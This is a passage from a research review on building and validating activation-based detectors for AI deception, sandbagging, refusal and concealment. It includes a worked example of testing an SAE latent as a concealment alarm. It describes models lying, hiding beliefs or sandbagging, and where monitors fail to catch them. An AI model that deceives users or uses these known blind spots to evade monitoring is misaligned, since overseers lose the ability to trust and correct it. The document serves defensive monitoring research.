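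A monitor in real use may well encounter such passages and can reasonably use them, but an ordinary text filter could use them too. The main reason to read activations is to catch what the text doesn't reveal, and the classifiers performed close to chance on the silent sandbaggers.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme drop for classifiers of malicious requests, whose AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. A score that low means the classifiers ranked the benign request above the malicious one in nearly every pair, perhaps because the remaining cues were associated with the wrong label. Losing information alone would have left the score near 0.5.

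Al Zami and colleagues studied 139 lies about hazardous questions and 2,000 honest answers. Of the lies, 125 denied knowing the answer, compared with 135 of the honest answers. A rule that flags every denial of knowledge therefore catches 90% of the lies with a false-positive rate of 7%, for an AUROC of 0.916, without using any activations. To hold the wording constant, the team then compared only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were true.

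The researchers derived one group of directions from role-play by averaging the model's activations while it played deceptive characters and subtracting the average for honest ones. On the same replies, the three main role-play directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, below the 0.733 that random directions reached at the upper end of their 95% range. Even an arbitrary direction could separate the lies from the honest replies to some extent, because they answered different questions.

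The team also built a direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This "knowledge" direction scored 0.793 on Llama, above the random range. It also scored above the random range on Mistral's model and narrowly on Qwen's, but not on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. Using the same reply throughout removed one confound, but another remains because the two groups of questions differ in topic and form. A text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time.

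### Kinds of lie that the training set lacks

Researchers wrote much of the training text in these studies and presented it as the model's own output. Perhaps classifiers fail because activations differ when a model produces its own lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this with lies that open models generated. In 12 settings, they recorded what a model said when asked neutrally, then put it under pressure and checked whether it contradicted itself, collecting about 200,000 labelled examples.

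The detectors here were fine-tuned Gemma 3 models, not linear classifiers. The team trained them on half the kinds of lie to answer questions such as "Did you lie?" about a transcript. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those kinds but levelled off at 0.70–0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. Mixing more kinds of lie into the training data didn't help.

Surface similarity predicted how well lie detectors transferred better than the researchers' categories of lie did. A detector trained on models that falsely denied an ability worked well on models that played chess badly on purpose, but one trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Training a detector on a model's own lies is therefore not enough to make it work on other kinds of lies.

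Some of the failures may come from the labels. About 25% of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed the examples with full information about how each arose. A model that changes its answer under pressure may be confused, or may have guessed both times.

Cooney and colleagues raise the same doubt about models trained to lie. They surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model that believes a false statement isn't lying when it repeats it. The team therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One of them reasons that the user is female, then denies having any information about the user's gender.

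On ordinary prompted lies, the detectors that use activations or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance. On the 13 models, the median fell to 0.50–0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected for models whose reasoning revealed their lies.

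A classifier can fail on new kinds of lie even if its training examples contained the right information. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a classifier for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play. It scored 0.706 on a test of insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then split the role-play activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and kept the top 100.

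For each test, a search picked a small set of components, on average between 8 and 15, that worked best together. The classifier still learned its weights from role-play alone, but using only these components it reached 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging. A classifier trained directly on the test datasets did only slightly better, with 0.936 and 0.869. When the classifier used only the components to which the role-play classifier gave the most weight, it transferred about as poorly as before.

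The search needed labelled examples from the test dataset, so it shows what is possible but can't serve as a method for detecting unseen lies. As an alternative, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the role-play examples at both extremes of each component and judge how widely the contrast would apply. Keeping the 19 best-rated components closed 78% of the gap on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one training set.

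### Different refusals, similar steering

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (February 2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories of request in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, again as a difference between average activations. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech, and others covered requests that are incomplete, that no one could answer, or that treat the model as a person. They computed each direction from 32 requests in its category and 32 harmless ones, and most categories shared the same pool of harmless requests.

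Directions for different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Each direction runs from the average for the same pool of harmless requests to the average for one category. If these three averages are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees and their cosine is exactly 0.5. A typical pair of refusal categories may therefore be about as different from each other as each is from harmless requests, even though a cosine of 0.5 might suggest that their directions are half shared.

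Steering nevertheless had nearly the same effect with every direction. Gemma 2 9B refused 92–100% of the requests that called for refusal and 93–100% of the harmless ones. The manner of refusing differed. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, while the direction from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion.

A model that refuses almost everything leaves little room for differences, so these percentages partly reflect a ceiling. Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at weaker settings. In one exception, a Qwen model steered with the direction from incomplete requests refused only about half of each group.

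Results were less uniform when the researchers removed a direction from the model's activations. The next table shows the share of refusals that then turned into answers.

| Direction removed | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one category (range over 11) | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| From a mixture of all 11 | 81% | 70% | 87% |

The paper's text describes a stronger effect on safety refusals than these figures suggest, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. If any one of several signals can produce a refusal, that redundancy would explain both the steering and the removal results. The SAE analysis fits this account, since it found a small core of latents that were active across categories and many others that appeared in only one or a few.

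*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) cites earlier work which found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, at different token positions. Joad and colleagues collected all four combinations of harmful or harmless requests that the model refused or answered. But they computed their directions and chose their latents using only harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. This confounds harmfulness with refusal, because a signal for either one looks the same in those two groups.

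### One concept or several

These failures may occur because deception is several different things inside a model, so no single direction can represent it. Deception may also be one thing, and researchers have chosen examples that capture something else.

Natarajan and colleagues favour the first explanation and advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them and train a classifier for each. von Klinski and colleagues' results support the second, because adding training examples in one more format fixed failures that had looked fundamental. Yoo and Skapars's results also support the second, because the role-play examples already contained a direction that transferred.

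In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that general and specialised truth directions both exist. They trained classifiers on five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth, and each worked well on the other kinds. But all of them scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A classifier trained on every kind of example together did well on each kind. The team concludes that poor transfer between two kinds of lie doesn't rule out a general direction.

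That inference is sound, but success after joint training doesn't show that the probe has found a single concept either. Suppose one kind of lie raises one neuron from 0 to 1, another kind does the same to a second neuron, and honest answers leave both at 0. A classifier trained on one kind is at chance on the other. The sum of the two neurons detects both kinds perfectly, although they have nothing in common. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be such sums. This would explain why steering with a general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering with most of the specialised directions increased it.

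A third kind of lie, absent from training, would distinguish the two cases, because a general direction would still work on it and the sum would be at chance. The evidence is mixed. Hopkins and colleagues got 0.70–0.75 on new kinds of lie, and more variety in training didn't help. Al Zami and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, while training on five datasets at a time and testing on the remaining one gave 0.850. These scores suggest some shared signal, though shared wording could also produce them.

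Part of the disagreement is about labels, and no experiment can settle that part. The table shows how three of these studies would label two statements a model makes after being told to act as a dishonest person.

| Statement | Label from the instruction (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | Label from the facts (von Klinski and colleagues) | Label from what the user expects (one test by Ying and colleagues) |
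|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | Deceptive | Honest | Deceptive |
| "Paris is in Italy" | Deceptive | Deceptive | Honest |

The labels in the last two columns are exact opposites, so a classifier that succeeds by one standard has to fail by the other on these inputs, however good its training examples are. In this sense "deception" has several meanings, and anyone who trains a classifier to detect it has to pick one.

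Once the definition is fixed, bad examples seem to explain a large share of the remaining failures. The clearest case is the compliance scores, which went from almost completely backwards to perfect when only the examples changed. It is less clear whether bad examples also explain the failures on sycophancy and sandbagging. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and that a simple instruction to judge correctness changes them. This suggests real differences inside the model, even between tasks that share a definition of truth.

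A probe set meant to isolate one concept needs examples that break the concept's usual associations. For truth, it should include true answers that disobey an instruction, are unlikely in context or contradict the active persona, and false answers that follow the instruction, are likely in context or fit the persona. Lies and honest replies should use the same words wherever possible, and passages that announce the behaviour should appear equally often in both or not at all. The researcher should leave at least one kind of lie out of training to test whether the direction extends to it.

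If the concept covers several kinds of behavior, the same precautions apply within each kind, and each needs its own lies, matched honest examples and score. This takes far more data. Supporting a catch rate of 90% takes at least 29 random lies with no misses, so 16 kinds of deception would need at least 464 lies. The set should also include cases that belong to one kind but resemble another, such as an actor's false statement beside a salesman's, because a classifier for concealment that also flags fiction is not specific to concealment.

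The same choice arises for refusal. A team that wants one direction for all refusals should draw examples from every category, as the removal results show. If the team wants to know why a model refused, it needs a separate group of examples for each reason. Either way, the probe set has to include harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, because only these can separate recognizing harm from deciding to refuse.

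## A probe set designed from start to finish

Suppose a team finds an SAE latent whose top examples all show an assistant hiding something from its user. The team wants to label the latent "concealment" and use it as an alarm. This section follows the team from the first wording of the claim to the final report. The latent, the company and all counts about them are invented.

The same question applies to real latents. In the forum post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, James Hoffend used a model trained to hide an objective to examine 3,573 pairs of replies, one hiding the objective and the other admitting it. He reports 43 latents that were significantly more active on the replies that hid it. But the top examples for one of these latents were stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another responded to praise for the question followed by a change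 of subject. This second latent also separated the pairs in the ordinary version of the model, though the difference was about half as large, so it may just track polite deflection.

A latent for secrecy in general could also be mistaken for a concealment detector. Templeton and colleagues found one in Claude 3 Sonnet and labelled it "Secrecy or discreetness". Its examples included text about black ops and secret court orders. When they set it to five times its maximum, Claude planned to lie to the user and keep a secret.

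### The claim and the population

The team writes down two claims: that the latent fires on at least 80% of replies that conceal information from the user, and that most of the replies it fires on conceal information.

A reply counts as concealment if it meets three conditions:

- The assistant's context contains a fact, for example in a file or a tool result.
- The user asked for the fact or clearly needs it.
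- The reply leaves the user unaware that anything is missing.

Harmless secrecy means that the assistant follows an instruction to keep private information the user doesn't need, such as another customer's phone number.

This definition leaves out intent. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, although nothing in the system aims to mislead anyone. A claim about intent would need other inputs, such as trades the model has a reason to hide and trades it has no reason to hide.

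The team also has to define "fires", because a latent has a separate activation for every token. Here, a latent fires if its highest activation within the reply exceeds a threshold that the team fixed beforehand on other data. The choice of tokens can change the result, as it did for Hoffend, whose effect disappeared when he averaged over the whole conversation instead of the reply alone. With a maximum, a longer reply has more chances to cross the threshold, so the team keeps reply lengths similar when it writes its own inputs.

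The target population is every English reply that the company's assistant gave in November 2026. The strata are customer support, health, personal finance, shopping, coding agents, human resources and everything else. The team sets the human resources stratum aside for a final test.

### Checking the frame

The sampling frame is the company's log of conversations from users who allow research on their data. It leaves out business customers, who often give the assistant confidentiality instructions. Harmless secrecy is therefore probably more common in the full traffic than in the log, which would make the latent's precision lower on the full traffic.

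*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, is a good example of how to record such gaps. They forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave by having them answer real past conversations. They state that their data exclude temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and traffic from employees, enterprise customers, the API and the coding tool Codex, and that their estimates best represent the remaining traffic.

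Researchers outside a company rarely have its production logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a substitute, WildChat, which is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had recent OpenAI models answer about 100,000 of them and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in production. The predictions were within a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for such old data. But for the six categories most connected to agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. An outside team could use WildChat for the health stratum, but it would be unreliable for coding agents.

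### The natural sample

The natural sample consists of 20,000 replies drawn uniformly at random from the log. It has to be this large because concealment is rare. At a rate of 0.2%, 2,000 replies would contain about four cases, and 20,000 would contain about 40. The true rate may be lower than 0.2%, which is 200 per 100,000, because the misbehaviours that Williams and colleagues plotted mostly occurred between 1 and 100 times per 100,000 turns.

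Difficult conversations can't supply base rates, though they would take less work to collect. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.6 system card that error rates on its deliberately hard test cases don't represent average traffic. Williams and colleagues found that such cases also predict changes poorly. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half between models, the hard cases predicted the direction of change correctly in 7 of 13 comparisons, compared with 12 of 13 for simulated traffic.

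Reading all 20,000 replies would take one person more than 300 hours, so the team has a language model flag every reply that might withhold something. People then read every reply that was flagged or that activates the latent, about 1,400 in all, and 3,000 random replies from the rest, for a total of about 4,400.

| Group | Replies found | Replies that fire the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | 40 | 36 |
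| Harmless secrecy | 400 | 120 |
| Everything else | 19,560 | 196 |

This gives the target shares of 0.2%, 2% and 97.8%. It also gives the precision directly, because people read all 352 replies on which the unit fired. Of these, 36 conceal something, so the precision is about 10%.

The sample is much less informative about recall. If the 3,000 random replies contain no concealment, the remaining 18,600 could contain about 19 cases, by the rule of three. The latent would not have fired on any of these, so the true recall could be 36 out of 59, or 61%, even before allowing for chance in the 40 cases found.

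### The controlled set

The team writes its own inputs to measure recall and to separate concealment from the falsehood and instructions to keep quiet that usually accompany it. The inputs cover all eight combinations of the presence or absence of these three features. The team writes 50 inputs for each combination in each of five domains, for a total of 8 × 5 × 50 = 2,000 inputs.

In one of the shopping scenarios, a user asks a car dealer's assistant whether there is anything to know about a used car. The assistant's file contains a private note, which records a crash in the concealment versions and gives the previous owner's phone number in the others. The system prompt either tells the assistant not to mention the note or doesn't refer to it. The reply leaves out the note and says only that the car has had one owner and that the model came out in 2015. In the false versions, the reply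 gives the year as 2012, an error that doesn't hide anything. In half of the versions that are both false and concealing, the reply denies any crash instead, because a monitor has to catch outright lies too.

Apart from those denials, the reply is worded the same way whether or not it conceals anything. A latent for polite deflection would therefore fire equally often on both kinds of reply, and the team would notice.

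The probe set needs to include concealment that the model was not instructed to carry out. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained classifiers on Llama 3.1 70B to sort replies into fabrication, omission and honesty. Those trained on instructed deception recognised only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions when the model deceived without an instruction. Those trained on uninstructed deception recognised 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. A safety team that tested only instructed concealment could therefore learn little about the uninstructed cases, which worry it most.

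Each of the 250 scenarios appears in all eight versions, and the team uses ten wordings of the instruction in each domain. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) suggests that a single wording would be risky. Noël used 36 pairs of phrasings around identical tasks to compute directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Two directions from the same pair of phrasings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37, so adding more tasks with the same phrasing would hardly have helped. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine phrasings. This team isn't comparing models, so that estimate is only a rough guide to how many wordings it needs.

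### Labelling without seeing the activations

The people who label the inputs see each conversation in full, including the file and the system prompt, and they get the conversations in random order. They don't see the latent's activation or the combination the writer intended. If they knew the latent had fired, they might look harder for something hidden.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The narrow definition here avoids part of this problem because it requires the hidden fact to be in the context, where a reader can find it. But it doesn't cover facts the model knows only from training.

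The written labelling instructions should state that a false statement isn't always deceptive and that a true one can be, as the rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) does. That rubric also tells the grader to answer "none" when the evidence is unclear, and explains that a "none" doesn't certify the reply as honest.

Language models can do some of the labelling if people check them. Luikham compared a model's ratings with his own on 120 replies and found 85% agreement on fabrication and 82% on omission. The model tended to treat fabrication and omission as mutually exclusive, so it often missed an omission in a reply that also contained a fabrication. It also counted the absence of any fact as omission, even one the user didn't need. That second error would label harmless secrecy as concealment, and this team is testing the distinction between them. Abdelwahab and colleagues revised their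 labelling prompt until it was right on more than 90% of at least 360 hand-labelled examples. That standard is a reasonable minimum for the controlled set but too low for the natural sample, where even a 1% rate of false positives would produce 200 wrong labels beside 40 right ones. A second person therefore checks every reply labelled as concealment.

When the labels disagree with the intended combination, the team rewrites the input instead of dropping it. Dropping disputed inputs would leave only the obvious ones and probably inflate the recall.

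### The estimates

Each entry in this table is out of 250 inputs.

| Concealment | Instruction to keep quiet | Fires, true reply | Fires, false reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 226 | 228 |
| Yes | No | 222 | 224 |
| No | Yes (harmless secrecy) | 73 | 77 |
| No | No | 2 | 3 |

The latent fires on 90% of the concealment probes, 30% of the harmless secrecy probes and 1% of the rest. Whether the reply is false makes almost no difference. The instruction makes no difference when the reply conceals something, but it raises the rate from 1% to 30% when the reply doesn't. A probe set without harmless secrecy would not have shown this effect.

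The concealed facts are mostly bad news, so the latent could still be responding to bad news rather than concealment. The team writes 100 more inputs in which the assistant reports the crash openly. The latent fires on two of them, so it doesn't simply respond to bad news.

To find out what an activation means in practice, the team has to weight these rates. It might seem fair to count the three groups equally, and then 74% of the activations are concealment. (Without any weights, the figure is 85%, because half of the 2,000 inputs conceal something.) With the target shares it is

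$$\frac{0.002 \times 0.9}{0.002 \times 0.9 + 0.02 \times 0.3 + 0.978 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.00180}{0.01758} \approx 10\%$$

| Group | Fires on | Share of activations, equal thirds | Share of activations, target population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | 90% | 74% | 10% |
| Harmless secrecy | 30% | 25% | 34% |
| Everything else | 1% | 1% | 56% |

About 44% of activations in the target population involve secrecy of either kind. In a million replies, the latent would raise about 17,600 alarms, 1,800 of them correct, and would miss 200 cases of concealment.

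The controlled set couldn't have established the 10% precision on its own, even with exact base rates. The 1% activation rate for everything else comes from five activations among 500 inputs, so the true rate could be between about 0.3% and 2.3%, which would put the precision between 16% and 6%. The natural sample measures that rate on 19,560 replies and gives a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 14% for the precision.

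Errors in the base rate matter even more. If an outside team took the share of concealment from public data and was off by a factor of three, its precision estimate could be as low as 4% or as high as 26%.

The final test uses 400 inputs from human resources, written the same way. The team runs it once, after fixing the threshold and the description. The latent fires on 164 of the 200 concealing replies, or 82%, which is lower than in any of the other five domains. The margin of error is at least five points, so the test doesn't confirm the claimed 80% for new domains. If the team lowered the threshold to improve this figure, it would need another unseen domain to test the change.

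### Rewording the description

The first claim holds in the five domains, and the second is false. "Concealment" is therefore a bad label for the latent, although it fires on nearly all concealment. A better description would be:

> This unit responds to replies that withhold information, whether or not this misleads the user. It fires on about 90% of replies that conceal something the user needs, 30% of replies that keep something private harmlessly, and 1% of other replies. In English traffic from November 2026, about one in ten activations occurred on replies that concealed something the user needed, and more than half occurred on replies that involved no secrecy.

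The last clause shows that even "withholding information" is an incomplete description. Before settling on it, the team should read the 196 activations in the "everything else" group. If many of those replies open with praise for the question, for example, the team should next cross deflection with concealment.

The latent may still be useful for selecting conversations for a slower, more accurate check, since reading only the replies that fire it would raise the share with concealment from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10. It would be a poor choice for blocking replies automatically.

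### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The top examples share a phrase or an opening | The latent follows the wording | Use the same wording where the concept is absent |
| The latent fires only when the prompt asks for the behaviour | It follows the instruction | Add cases without an instruction |
| It fires on sarcasm, or on an actor rehearsing a lie | It follows false or suspicious content | Add honest inputs with such content |
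| Results change with the phrasing of the prompt | There are too few phrasings | Add phrasings, not more scenarios |
| Precision is high on written inputs and low in real traffic | The proportions are wrong, or a group is missing | Read a random sample of real activations |
| The description fits a neighbouring latent equally well | The description is too broad | Score both latents on hard negatives |
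| One domain scores far below the rest | Noise, or a real difference | Draw a new sample from it, then report it separately |

Two of these signs have appeared in published tests. *Position* (2026) tested the deception classifiers of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on honest inputs, including sarcasm, translations and rehearsed lines, and the classifiers often flagged them as deceptive. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite evidence that a description can predict a latent's activations but also fit unrelated latents.

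The team can also have a language model search for counterexamples to the finished description. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) does this for latents that supposedly track reasoning. The model writes text that contains no reasoning but is meant to activate the latent. The other test is whether the latent still fires when the model paraphrases reasoning that activated it.

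### What to report

| Item | Entry for this latent |
|---|---|
| Population | English replies from the company's assistant, November 2026 |
| Frame | Logs from users who allow research on their data |
| Selection rule | 20,000 replies drawn at random; 2,000 written inputs from 250 scenarios; 100 follow-up and 400 final-test inputs |
| Weights | 0.2% concealment, 2% harmless secrecy, 97.8% everything else |
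| Results by stratum | Recall of 84% for coding agents, 90–93% in the other four domains, 82% in human resources |
| Known omissions | Business customers, other languages, facts absent from the context |

Existing proposals cover parts of this list. Datasheets for datasets, a documentation format from 2021, describe a dataset as a whole. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) argues that this is too coarse for fact-checking benchmarks and asks for six items, including the origin of each kind of constructed example, a search for shortcuts and the score on the worst group. For explanations of single predictions, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) has a ten-item checklist covering the reference distribution, the sampling design, uncertainty and known failure modes. Ramaswamy and colleagues ask developers of labelling methods to fill in an existing "explainability fact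 sheet" and add results on how the probe set affects their explanations.

Neither checklist has a separate line for the target population or the weights. Without these, a reader of this team's report couldn't tell whether 74% or 10% was the relevant precision. The six items above are also incomplete. A report should add the exact model version, the threshold, the tokens used and the agreement between labellers, because another team would need all of these to repeat the work.

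### The cost, and what a small team can skip

People's time is the main expense. If each scenario takes 15 minutes to write and each reading takes a minute, the full design costs roughly:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Writing 300 scenarios | 75 |
| Two readings of 2,500 written inputs | 83 |
| One reading of 4,400 natural replies | 73 |
| Total | 231 |

That is nearly six weeks of work for one person, not counting second readings of the natural replies. The computing takes much less time. Noël's main experiments on ten small models took about six hours on one consumer graphics card, although a large model would need more expensive hardware.

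A small team should start with real activations. It can run about 11,400 random replies through the model, which should give 200 on which the latent fires, and mix in 50 on which it doesn't so that the readers don't know whether it fired on a given reply. Reading them takes about four hours and gives the precision to within about four points, which is more than enough to reject "concealment" as a label. The team doesn't need base rates for this, so it can skip searching the other replies for concealment unless it wants to estimate recall in real traffic or predict the precision for another product.

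Writing a few examples of harmless secrecy is also worthwhile. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) describes checking candidate latents on eight positive texts, eight hard negatives and four neutral ones. A latent that fires on 30% of texts about harmless secrecy has a 94% chance of firing on at least one of eight such texts, so a set of twenty can expose a bad label. It is too small to confirm that a label is right, because a latent that fires on all eight positive texts could still have a recall as low as 69%.

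If the label passes these checks, the team can build a smaller controlled set with three domains and 20 inputs for each combination, or 480 in all. It can accept less precise estimates for each domain, but it should keep the harmless-secrecy inputs, the varied phrasings and the unseen domain. Every team should list the known omissions, since this takes only a few minutes.
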